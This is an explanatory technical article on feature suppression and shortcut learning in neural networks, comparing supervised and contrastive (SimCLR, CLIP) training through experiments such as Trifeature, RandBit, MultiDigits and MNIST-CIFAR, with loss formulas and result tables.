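# Feature suppression and shortcut learning in supervised and contrastive training of neural networks

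## Features, shortcuts and the two kinds of training

Feature suppression is the failure of a neural network to represent one useful property of its input because another useful property is present. A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, the weights, start out random. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. If learning either of two properties would reduce the loss, the network may learn the easier one and neglect the other, and this may go unnoticed until the easier one stops being useful. Experiments in 2020 and 2021 showed this clearly for contrastive training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Networks trained with labels seemed to avoid the problem in those experiments, but other experiments from the same period found that they neglected features too.

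Hermann and Lampinen introduced Trifeature, a set of artificial images that illustrates the problem, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). Each image shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. The set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images in total. Researchers still use it. For example, *SynCo* (2026) pairs Trifeature images to test how networks combine two inputs.

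Whoever creates the images also decides which properties occur together. Suppose every triangle is red, every trapezoid is orange, and each other shape has its own colour, and the network is trained to name the shape. Colour then predicts the correct answer as reliably as shape does, which raises the question of whether the network learns both.

Colour and shape are both *predictive features* here, meaning properties of the input that carry information about the answer. A *shortcut feature* is a predictive feature that is easy to extract and works on the training data but fails when conditions change. A *core feature* still gives the right answer where the shortcut fails. Nothing in the training images marks colour as the shortcut, but it becomes one when the model is given a blue triangle and the right answer is still "triangle".

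In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers mean a feature that fails when the data shift, some a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and some a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. Li and colleagues define one feature as a shortcut with respect to another for a given network, using evidence from pairs of inputs on which the two features disagree. This definition suits Trifeature, where the term applies only once there are images on which colour and shape disagree.

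### Learning from labels

In supervised training every image comes with its correct answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a batch of $n$ images is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot h_i)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(w_c\cdot h_i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's representation of image $i$, the list of numbers its second-to-last layer outputs, and $y_i$ is the image's correct class. The last layer has a list of weights $w_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and the product $w_c\cdot h_i$ is the network's score for class $c$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With ten classes, the loss is $\log 10$, about 2.3, if the network gives every class the same probability, and about 0.01 if it gives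 the correct class a probability of 99%.

The formula has no term for how the network computed the probability, so on images where every triangle is red, a network that recognises only colours can bring the loss as close to zero as one that recognises shapes, or one that recognises both.

### Learning from pairs of altered images

Contrastive training does without labels. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from a few simple parts:

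1. Take a batch of $N$ images and alter each one twice, at random, by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The result is $2N$ altered images, or views. The general name for such alterations is data augmentation.
2. Pass every view through the encoder, which is the network one actually wants to train, to get a representation $h$.
3. Pass $h$ through a small second network, the projection head, to get a shorter list of numbers $z$.
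4. Compare the $z$ of each view with the $z$ of every other view in the batch. The other view of the same image is the positive. The remaining $2(N-1)$ views are the negatives. Adjust both networks so that positives move together and negatives move apart.
5. When training ends, throw away the projection head and keep the encoder.

The batches can be enormous. With 8,192 images there are 16,382 negatives for every positive pair.

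The loss in step 4 is a version of InfoNCE, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a view $i$ whose positive is $j$ it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the other $2N-1$ views. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much more the closest negatives influence training than the others do. At $\tau = 0.5$, a negative with similarity 0.5 has 2.2 times the influence of one with similarity 0.1. At $\tau = 0.1$, it has 55 times the influence.

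The two losses have the same formula. In the contrastive loss, $\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau$ replaces the scores $w_c\cdot h_i$, the other views in the batch replace the classes, and the correct class is the view that came from the same image. The 2018 paper that introduced InfoNCE describes it as the cross-entropy of classifying the positive sample correctly. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a batch of $N$ images as a classification problem with $N$ classes, one per image. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the correspondence also holds with unlimited negatives, where the suitably normalised loss converges to a cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives and the distribution that the encoder implies.

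The main difference between the two kinds of training is the label. In contrastive training, each image is its own class, so any feature that survives the alterations and distinguishes images is predictive. Suppose a batch contains 512 Trifeature images in which the three features vary independently, and the alterations leave all three intact. Each view then has 1,022 negatives, of which about 102 share its colour, about 10 share its colour and shape, and about 1 shares all three features. Colour alone rules out about nine-tenths of the negatives, and shape and texture rule out most of the rest. In principle, then, every feature helps, so it is surprising that suppression first showed up so sharply in contrastive training.

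A feature can therefore also be predictive in one kind of training but not in the other. For example, if the labels name shapes and texture varies independently of them, texture doesn't help predict the label in supervised training, but it still helps tell one image from another in contrastive training.

Whether contrastive training suppresses a particular feature depends on the augmentations used. Chen and colleagues noticed that most crops of one photograph have similar colours, and that a histogram of pixel values is enough to tell photographs apart. They suspected that networks trained with cropping alone were exploiting this, so they also distorted the colours. Increasing the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's representation from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same change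 lowered the accuracy of supervised networks from 77.0% to 75.7%. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) removed colour distortion and greyscaling from their own Trifeature experiments to preserve colour.

### Represented, used, and the untrained baseline

The question "Does the network learn both?" combines three questions: whether the network represents shape at all, whether it uses shape to produce its answers, and whether it represents shape better or worse than it did before training.

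Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a network represents a feature. They freeze the trained network, record its activations (the outputs of its units) on a set of images, and train a single linear layer to predict the feature from those activations. High accuracy on new images means that the feature is *decodable*. If every triangle in the probe's images is red, a probe for shape can score perfectly by using colour, so Hermann and Lampinen trained their probes on images whose features were uncorrelated.

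A probe can overstate or understate what a network represents. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, which is one reason to use a linear one. But a linear probe's failure shows only that the information is not linearly readable, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. The network might still encode it nonlinearly. Hermann and Lampinen checked this in experiments on strings of bits, where nonlinear probes recovered only slightly more of a suppressed feature than linear ones did.

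The untrained baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the same network with random weights. It is often well above chance, because random weights transform an image but preserve much of the information in it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network. In a second dataset, of large letters made out of small letters, probes on the untrained network identified the large and small letters each more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. A probe accuracy of 60% after training could therefore mean that training made a feature easier or harder to decode, depending on the baseline. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature "enhanced" if its decodability ends above the baseline and "suppressed" if it ends below.

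To find out whether a network uses a feature, one has to change the feature and observe the output. One can test the network on images where a competing feature no longer predicts the label, or degrade the feature in the input. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed shape by shuffling image patches, texture by smoothing, and colour by converting to grey. Accuracy held up best when only shape was left and fell almost to zero when only colour was left. These results are evidence of which features the networks rely on, but they do not show which features a probe could find in their internal representations.

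Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) to count objects, then transplanted activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from the object patches, but transplanting their activations changed the answer. The proper way to test whether a network uses a feature is therefore to intervene, not to probe, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) also concludes.

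The tests can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network has been trained on images where colour and shape each determine the label, and each has ten values, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| Feature | Probe, random weights | Probe, after training | Network's own accuracy when only this feature predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 97% |
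| Shape | 60% | 45% | 11% |

The network represents shape, since the probe's 45% accuracy is far above chance, but it represents shape worse than it did before training. It also makes almost no use of shape, since its answers are barely better than guesses when colour no longer helps. Two researchers could examine this same network and reach different conclusions. One who compares the probe's accuracy with chance will report that the network learned shape anyway, while one who compares it with the accuracy on random weights will report that training suppressed shape. If the probe's accuracy were 85% and everything else stayed the same, training would have improved the representation of shape considerably, but the network would still make almost no use of it.

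Even a perfect probe score doesn't measure how strongly the network represents the feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a 32-bit string, the value of one bit and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both. Yet the easier feature, the single bit, accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and a plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost only that feature.

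### A strict definition of suppression

Most experiments measure suppression by degrees, with probes. Robinson and colleagues wanted something they could prove theorems about. They describe an image by $n$ features $z = (z^1,\dots,z^n)$, each drawn independently of the others, and a function $g$ that turns the features into an image, with different features always giving different images. The encoder $f$ sends each image to a point on a sphere. Now pick a set of features $S$, say shape alone, hold it at some value $z^S$, and let everything else vary. The encoded images form a cloud of points, and $\mu(\cdot\mid z^S)$ is the distribution of that cloud. Then

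$$f \text{ suppresses } S \text{ if } \mu(\cdot\mid z^S)=\mu(\cdot\mid \bar z^S) \text{ for every pair } z^S, \bar z^S$$

$$f \text{ distinguishes } S \text{ if } \mu(\cdot\mid z^S) \text{ and } \mu(\cdot\mid \bar z^S) \text{ have disjoint support whenever } z^S\neq\bar z^S$$

An encoder suppresses shape if its embeddings of triangles have the same distribution as its embeddings of circles, so that no probe could tell the two shapes apart better than chance. It distinguishes shape if the two distributions don't overlap.

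These are extremes, and most real networks fall in between. The network in the table does not suppress shape in this sense, because its shape probe beats chance. The definition also requires the features to be independent. If every triangle is red and every other shape has its own colour too, an encoder that responds only to colour will still give each shape its own cloud. Robinson and colleagues themselves use the looser sense when they report experiments. For photographs with digits pasted over them, they call the photographic features suppressed when a linear probe does worse after training than at initialization.

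Wu and colleagues define suppression much more broadly. They say a representation exhibits suppression if the best linear readout of any feature on a chosen list leaves any error. By this definition, the network in the table suppresses shape, and it would still do so if the probe scored 85%, even though the comparison with random weights would then show enhancement. A claim that a feature is suppressed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

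### Three positions

Researchers have given three answers to the question about colour and shape. The first is that suppression is a problem of contrastive training, and that supervised networks given the same images learn both features. This answer rests on *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020). The second is that supervised training suppresses features too, sometimes even features that predict the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen supply the main early evidence for this. The third, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), is that supervised networks often learn the core feature well but fail to use it because their last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

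## The case that suppression is a contrastive problem

SimCLR's colour distortion deals with one easy feature, colour. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues asked what happens when no known augmentation removes the easy feature. They built three image datasets in which they could control how strongly an easy feature competed with a harder one. They also trained supervised networks on two of these datasets, and those networks did not neglect the harder feature.

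Researchers still blame contrastive training for suppression. In 2026, for example, Wu and colleagues treated suppression as a weakness of the standard contrastive objectives. They wanted to pretrain networks on images of white blood cells to help diagnose a rare leukaemia.

### Digits pasted on photographs

The first set, DigitOnImageNet, combines ImageNet photographs with handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Chen and colleagues assigned each photograph one digit image and pasted nine copies of it at fixed positions before applying SimCLR's usual augmentations, so a crop usually contains at least part of a digit.

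They then varied the number of distinct digit images in the training set. With one, every photograph has the same digit, so the digit can't help a network tell photographs apart. With ten, a photograph in a batch of 1,024 shares its digit with about 102 others. With 1,000, it shares its digit with about one other, so the digit alone is nearly enough to identify the photograph within the batch.

As the number of distinct digits rose, linear probes on SimCLR's representation got better at reading the digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely changed this trade-off. Supervised ResNet-50 networks, trained on the same images with ImageNet labels, classified the objects about equally well regardless of the number of digits. However, each digit was tied to a photograph rather than to an ImageNet class,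 so SimCLR could use it to match views of the same photograph, but the supervised networks could not use it to predict the class.

### A large digit next to a small one

The second set, MultiDigits, has no photographs. Each image is a canvas of 112×112 pixels with two MNIST digits on it. One digit always measures 20×20 pixels, while the other ranges from 20×20 to 80×80. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these images, either with SimCLR or with labels, and used the same random cropping and resizing for both. They then trained linear probes on canvases that held a single digit, so that a probe for the small digit had nothing else to go by. The probes read the small digit with these accuracies:

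| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| 40×40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 16.6% |
| 50×50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| 60×60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% | 16.6% |
| 70×70 | 99.1% | 19.8% | 74.5% | 16.9% |
| 80×80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2 the collapse is abrupt. The small digit is still fairly readable when the large digit measures 50×50 but almost unreadable at 60×60. The lower temperature delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. SimCLR reaches 99.4% accuracy on the large digit at the largest size. The supervised network represents both digits with at least 99% accuracy at every size.

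Chen and colleagues showed that SimCLR can handle several objects at once, even though it turns the whole image into a single vector, by training it on canvases with many digits of equal size. With eight digits placed at random, its probe accuracy was 98.9%, against 99.4% for supervised training. The problem arises when one object dominates. An 80×80 digit covers sixteen times the area of a 20×20 one, and it is easier to decode even before training. A probe on a network with random weights classifies it correctly 29.0% of the time.

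After SimCLR training, accuracy on the small digit is 20.3%, slightly above the 16.5% from random weights, so the digit isn't suppressed relative to that baseline. SimCLR failed to improve the network's representation of the digit but didn't damage it. When the other digit is equally small, the same training raises accuracy to 98.7%. The difference between these two training runs is good evidence of suppression because only the size of the competing digit changed.

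### A few random bits

RandBit is the most artificial of the three sets and the most useful for understanding the mechanism. Chen and colleagues added extra channels to each image's usual red, green and blue. Every pixel of an extra channel has the same value, 0 or 1, and together the extra channels encode a random binary number unrelated to what the image shows. The augmentations alter only the original channels, so both views of an image carry the same number.

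On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits reduced probe accuracy to the level of a network that does not use the image at all. The results on MNIST and ImageNet were similar. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not help, and neither did momentum contrast's memory of earlier examples, which supplies more negatives.

A short calculation shows why so few bits suffice. Suppose the encoder reads only the code, which has $b$ bits, and compares each view with one positive and 1,023 negatives. The positive has the same code, so its similarity is 1. There are $2^b$ possible codes, so on average $1023/2^b$ of the negatives have the same code by chance, and their similarity is 1 too. All other negatives have a lower similarity, and at a low enough temperature their contribution to the sum in the InfoNCE loss is negligible. The loss is then about

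$$L(b) \approx \log\left(1 + \frac{1023}{2^b}\right)$$

| Bits in the code | Negatives with the same code | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With no code, the network can only guess among 1,024 candidates, and the loss is $\log 1024$, or about 6.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A ten-bit code removes about nine-tenths of that, leaving roughly 0.69. (The true average is about 0.57, because the number of matching negatives varies from batch to batch.) With fifteen bits, the loss is 0.03 before the network has learned anything about the picture. Learning to recognise every object in ImageNet could then lower the loss by at most 0.03.

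More negatives would restore the incentive to learn, but the number needed grows quickly. The loss depends on the ratio of negatives to possible codes, and each additional bit doubles the number of codes, so the number of negatives must also double to keep the loss the same. To leave as much to learn at 15 bits as at 10, the batch would need about 32,700 negatives instead of 1,023. At 30 bits it would need more than a billion examples, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, is more than most datasets contain.

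They also tested this directly by training networks on images that consisted only of binary channels, using just the part of the loss that spreads representations apart. This part stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required an exponentially larger batch.

The RandBit experiments include no supervised comparison. Chen and colleagues instead compared SimCLR with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and found that the extra bits affected the autoencoder far less. This makes sense, because the bits help to reconstruct only the extra channels, and the network still has to reproduce the digit or photograph. BYOL, which pulls views together without using negatives, also suffered from suppression in preliminary runs, so explicit negatives are probably not essential to the problem.

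The best argument for blaming contrastive training is that it treats every image as its own class, so a random code in the image helps identify that class. The same code would not help predict a label that a person had chosen. Robinson and colleagues make a milder version of this argument. They hold that the optimiser and the architecture bias both supervised and contrastive training towards some features, but that contrastive training is also biased by the choice of pairs the network must tell apart.

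### When a lower loss goes with worse features

If the easy feature is enough to achieve a low loss, a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better representation. Robinson and colleagues tested this on 33 SimCLR encoders trained on Trifeature. The encoders differed in temperature and in how heavily training emphasised hard negatives, the negatives most similar to the image being compared. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to have lower probe error for colour but higher error for shape and texture.

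STL-digits places copies of an MNIST digit in a three-by-three grid over a photograph from STL10, a ten-class collection. Across seven encoders trained on these images, a lower loss again went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. At the settings that made images easiest to tell apart, probes recognised the objects less well than they had before the encoders were trained. SimCLR training did not push recognition of the small digit in MultiDigits below its level before training.

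These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. To compare the encoders, Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which favours encoders trained near that temperature. The low losses may therefore partly reflect training settings that happen to favour colour. But Robinson and colleagues also proved, under idealised assumptions, that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible loss.

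In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of comparing different settings by following a single network through training. They trained it on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports, using the method of CLIP, a widely used model with one encoder for images and another for text. The positive for each image is its own text, and the negatives are the other texts in the batch.

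Gao and colleagues tested the model on 14 clinical findings by comparing each X-ray with short text descriptions. At a batch size of 128, its performance rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. A supervised classifier with the same image network and training data showed no such decline.

They also mapped which parts of an X-ray matched the phrase for an enlarged heart. At the model's peak, the best match was in the correct region 39.4% of the time. By the end of training, this had fallen to 21.3%, and the matches had shifted from the heart to markers and medical devices.

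Their explanation uses nearly the same formula as the RandBit calculation. Many reports fit any given X-ray, because statements such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) are true of many patients. If $m$ reports in a batch fit equally well, a model that relies only on clinical content can't get the loss below $\log m$. With 16 such reports, the limit is 2.77 nats. To go lower, the model has to use something that links the image to its own report, such as a marker at the edge of the film. Supervised training doesn't reward such a link, because the labels only record which findings are present.

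Gao and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial images of simple coloured objects, with descriptions that overlapped in the same way. Performance peaked at about the loss the formula predicted.

This is the most realistic comparison supporting the contrastive explanation, because nobody planted the markers and the supervised network had the same data and architecture. But it measures how well X-rays match text descriptions, so a linear probe might still find the enlarged heart in the image representation despite the late decline.

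### Planted shortcuts in captions and photographs

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) deliberately added a shortcut to image–text pairs. They gave each photograph its own number, pasted it onto the photograph in MNIST digits, and appended it to each of the photograph's five captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They then tested how well the models found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six success rates, in percent, so a perfect score is 600.

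| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

When the test images and captions also had numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ failed almost completely, because it had learned to match only numbers. CLIP had already learned a lot from its original training, but it did worse after fine-tuning than before.

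The pasted numbers do harm because they are a shortcut, not because they cover parts of the photographs. When Bleeker and colleagues put numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they can't help with matching, CLIP's scores did not fall, and VSE++'s fell slightly when only the captions had numbers. As in RandBit, the damage grew with the number of bits. When every pair had the same number, CLIP's scores did not change, and the more distinct numbers there were, the worse both models did when tested without them.

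A watermark can do the same to images without captions. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered the top left ninth of each image with a different patch of random pixels. SimCLR's probe accuracy fell to chance level on both datasets, from 70.2% to 10.0% on STL10 and from 15.3% to 0.1% on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images from SimCLR's representation, it reproduced the watermark and little else.

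Two other methods were hardly affected. A masked autoencoder, which hides three-quarters of an image and learns to reconstruct the hidden part, lost 0.2 points on ImageNet and gained 0.7 on STL10. Wang and colleagues' own method improved slightly on both. It uses two views of each image, as SimCLR does, so training on pairs of views does not make suppression inevitable. Unlike SimCLR, it trains the encoder to keep all the information in one view that helps predict the other.

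However, the conditions favoured the watermark. The encoder had only three convolutional layers. The augmentations were flips and crops, without colour distortion, and the crops kept at least 80% of the image, so the patch usually survived. SimCLR's 15.3% on clean ImageNet images is far below the roughly 70% that Chen and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-50. The experiment shows that a watermark can completely dominate contrastive training, but not how often this happens in a well-tuned system.

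Wang and colleagues did not train a supervised network. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) provides a rough substitute by comparing SimCLR and supervised training, with the same augmentations, on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of fog, frost and other corruptions. With fog and frost, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. This fits the idea that labels help a network keep using features of the object. It is only indirect evidence about suppression, though, because fog both adds something new to the image and hides the object.

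### Emotion in speech

The features planted in these examples were of no use outside training. An audio experiment shows that one useful feature can also displace another, even when nobody intends it. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, trained a model to match sound clips with their captions, then added a large amount of speech to the training data, including about 150,000 clips of single spoken words. The model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

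To improve emotion accuracy, Tonmoy first trained the model further on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, but emotion accuracy did not change. Tonmoy then tried a collection a quarter of that size, in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in six different emotions. Emotion accuracy rose to 50.8%, well above where it had started, and keyword accuracy fell by only five points, so the model evidently had the capacity for both features.

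Tonmoy argues that contrastive training teaches a feature only if the model can't tell the positive from the negatives without it. If a caption mentions a man yelling and ducks in the background, the ducks are enough to identify the clip, so the model doesn't need to learn the yelling. The model needs tone of voice to tell clips apart when hundreds of them contain the same sentence.

The actors' recordings resemble the emotion test, which also uses actors and fixed sentences, so some of the improvement may come from that similarity. Tonmoy therefore went back to the 29,428 clips and changed only their captions, replacing 25,392 different descriptions with 16 that gave little besides the emotion. Emotion accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 22.1% with the original captions, and the difference appeared in all three repetitions. Grouping clips with similar captions into the same batch, without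 making the captions identical, had no such effect. On a second test, which used improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy by only about two points.

This partly supports the contrastive explanation, because sixteen captions that name emotions are practically class labels, and the neglected feature came back when the training task became more like supervised classification. But Tonmoy's explanation, that a model neglects features it doesn't need, can also apply to training with labels. Labels don't guarantee that every feature is necessary, as the red triangles show.

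Chen and colleagues acknowledged that suppression may also exist in supervised learning, though in a different form. They described supervised learning as a kind of contrastive loss between examples and class labels, and cited Hermann and Lampinen's experiments as part of their evidence.

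## The case that supervised training suppresses features too

Supervised networks could ignore the digits pasted on ImageNet photographs without losing accuracy, because the digits did not predict the class. In a second group of experiments, the easy feature does predict the label, so a supervised network can use it as a shortcut. These networks often neglect the harder feature, and some do so even when it predicts the label better.

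### What cross-entropy leaves optional

When every shape has its own colour, cross-entropy does not penalise a network for recognising only colours. Information theory makes this precise. Let $Y$ be the label and $h$ the network's representation of the image. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the image, and $H(Y\mid h)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. The average cross-entropy loss can't fall below $H(Y\mid h)$, so

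$$I(Y;h) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid h)\ \geq\ H(Y)-L_{\text{CE}}$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much $h$ reveals about the label. With seven equally common shapes, $H(Y)$ is $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats, and a loss of zero requires $h$ to contain all of it. If each shape has its own colour, colour alone provides all 1.95 nats, so shape adds nothing.

The bound allows a network to neglect the harder feature but doesn't favour doing so, and it implies that neglect raises the loss when the easy feature is unreliable. If colour matches the label only 80% of the time, shape adds information, and a network that ignores shape has a higher loss than necessary.

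Networks sometimes ignore parts of the input that should change their output. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which networks did not respond to large changes in label-relevant parts of the input.

### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen probed AlexNet and ResNet-50 before training them on Trifeature images. Colour was the easiest feature to decode from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

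They then trained networks on 3,430 images in which only one feature predicted the label. There were seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. Training made the predictive feature more decodable than it was with random weights, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. It made the irrelevant features less decodable, although they stayed above chance. So when shape alone predicts the label, a few thousand images are enough for a network to improve its representation of shape.

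The next networks were trained on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. In one training set of 4,900 images every shape had its own colour, and in another every shape had its own texture. In both architectures, colour ended up much more decodable than shape, and shape much more decodable than texture. The features ranked in the same order before training.

When two features both predicted the label, training sometimes left a network representing one of them worse than an untrained network did. *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”* (2020) reports this result for shape when colour was the other feature, in two of the three AlexNet layers that Hermann and Lampinen probed and in the one ResNet-50 layer they probed. When the two features were shape and texture, AlexNet represented texture worse than an untrained network did in one of the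 three layers.

The decodability of irrelevant features also falls below the baseline, so a fall alone does not show that two features compete. The comparison with the first set of networks does show this, because shape became more decodable when it was the only predictor of the label, but less decodable in some layers when colour also predicted it.

Hermann and Lampinen also varied the strength of the correlation. One feature always predicted the label perfectly, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation) and 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half of the triangles are red and the rest have various other colours. The second feature usually stayed at or fell below its untrained level, and how far it fell hardly depended on the correlation until the correlation was very high. At 0.9, AlexNet represented the second feature slightly better than an untrained network did. Over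 most of the range, then, training did about as little for a correlated feature as for an irrelevant one. The information bound allows this, because the second feature adds no information about the label beyond what the first provides.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* lists two open concerns: whether the results carry over to real settings such as ImageNet, and the lack of control over feature difficulty. The second concern is fair for Trifeature. Colours, shapes and textures differ in many ways, and using subtler colours and bolder shapes might reverse the ranking. Decodability before training is a measure of difficulty, but it depends on the network and the images. Hermann and Lampinen's other task, which uses strings of bits, gives difficulty a clearer meaning.

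### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Each input in this task is a string of 32 bits. The first 16 contain an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contain an XOR feature, which depends on whether two particular bits are equal. No linear layer can compute XOR, so the network has to combine the bits in a hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen kept the XOR feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%.

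When the easy feature has a predictivity of 0.8, ignoring the XOR feature is expensive. The two features err independently, so one can calculate the lowest loss a network could reach on new data with each of them:

| Features the network uses | Lowest loss (nats) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 50% |
| Easy feature only | 0.50 | 80% |
| XOR feature only | 0.33 | 90% |
| Both | 0.25 | 90% |

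Adding the XOR feature to the easy one would halve the loss, but the five-layer networks preferred the easy feature at this setting. Hermann and Lampinen measured this preference by testing the networks on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label.

Probes likewise recovered the XOR feature reliably only when the networks were using it. Nonlinear probes with a 64-unit hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than linear ones, and their accuracy still dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive. Individual input bits could be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when the feature they belonged to was useless. The networks had therefore kept much of the raw input without computing the XOR.

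The order of learning may explain part of this. The supplement tracks networks during training in a setting where the easy feature has a predictivity of only 0.65. Before training, probes decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature only at chance. The networks learn the easy feature first, then rely on it less as they learn the XOR feature. Even at the end of training, they use the more predictive XOR feature less than 80% of the time.

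Although the networks saw only 256 training examples, that is enough data to identify the XOR feature. The XOR of the correct pair of bits matches the label in about 230 of the 256 examples, whereas the XOR of an unrelated pair matches in about 128, give or take 8. The networks also learned the XOR feature from the same number of examples when the easy feature was a poor predictor.

The small training set may still matter in another way. An easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 is wrong on about 51 of 256 examples, and a network can memorise these exceptions. The network's training loss then falls to near zero without the XOR feature, so the penalty in the table appears only on new data. If this is the explanation, more data should weaken the preference for the easy feature.

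### Digits and vehicles

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in which the two features occupy separate parts of the image. Each image joins a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph, one above the other. The first class always pairs a zero with a car, and the second always pairs a one with a truck. There are 50,000 training images, so the results do not depend on having little data.

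Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image the networks used by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. This broke the link between the replaced half and the label. They report the effect as AUC, which measures how well the network's scores separate the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

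| Network | AUC with random digits | AUC with random vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

When the digits were randomized, every network's accuracy fell to chance. Randomizing the vehicles changed nothing, not even the distribution of the networks' scores. The networks were no less confident about a zero above a truck, even though that combination never appeared in training.

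GoogLeNet could learn the vehicles, reaching 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the photographs alone. But the digits are much simpler. A linear classifier gets 99.9% of them right, compared with 68.9% of the vehicles.

The 95.4% also shows a weakness in the design. A network can classify the digits almost perfectly but makes some mistakes on the vehicles, so in practice the digits are both easier to learn and more predictive. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data, where they could set exactly how predictive each feature was.

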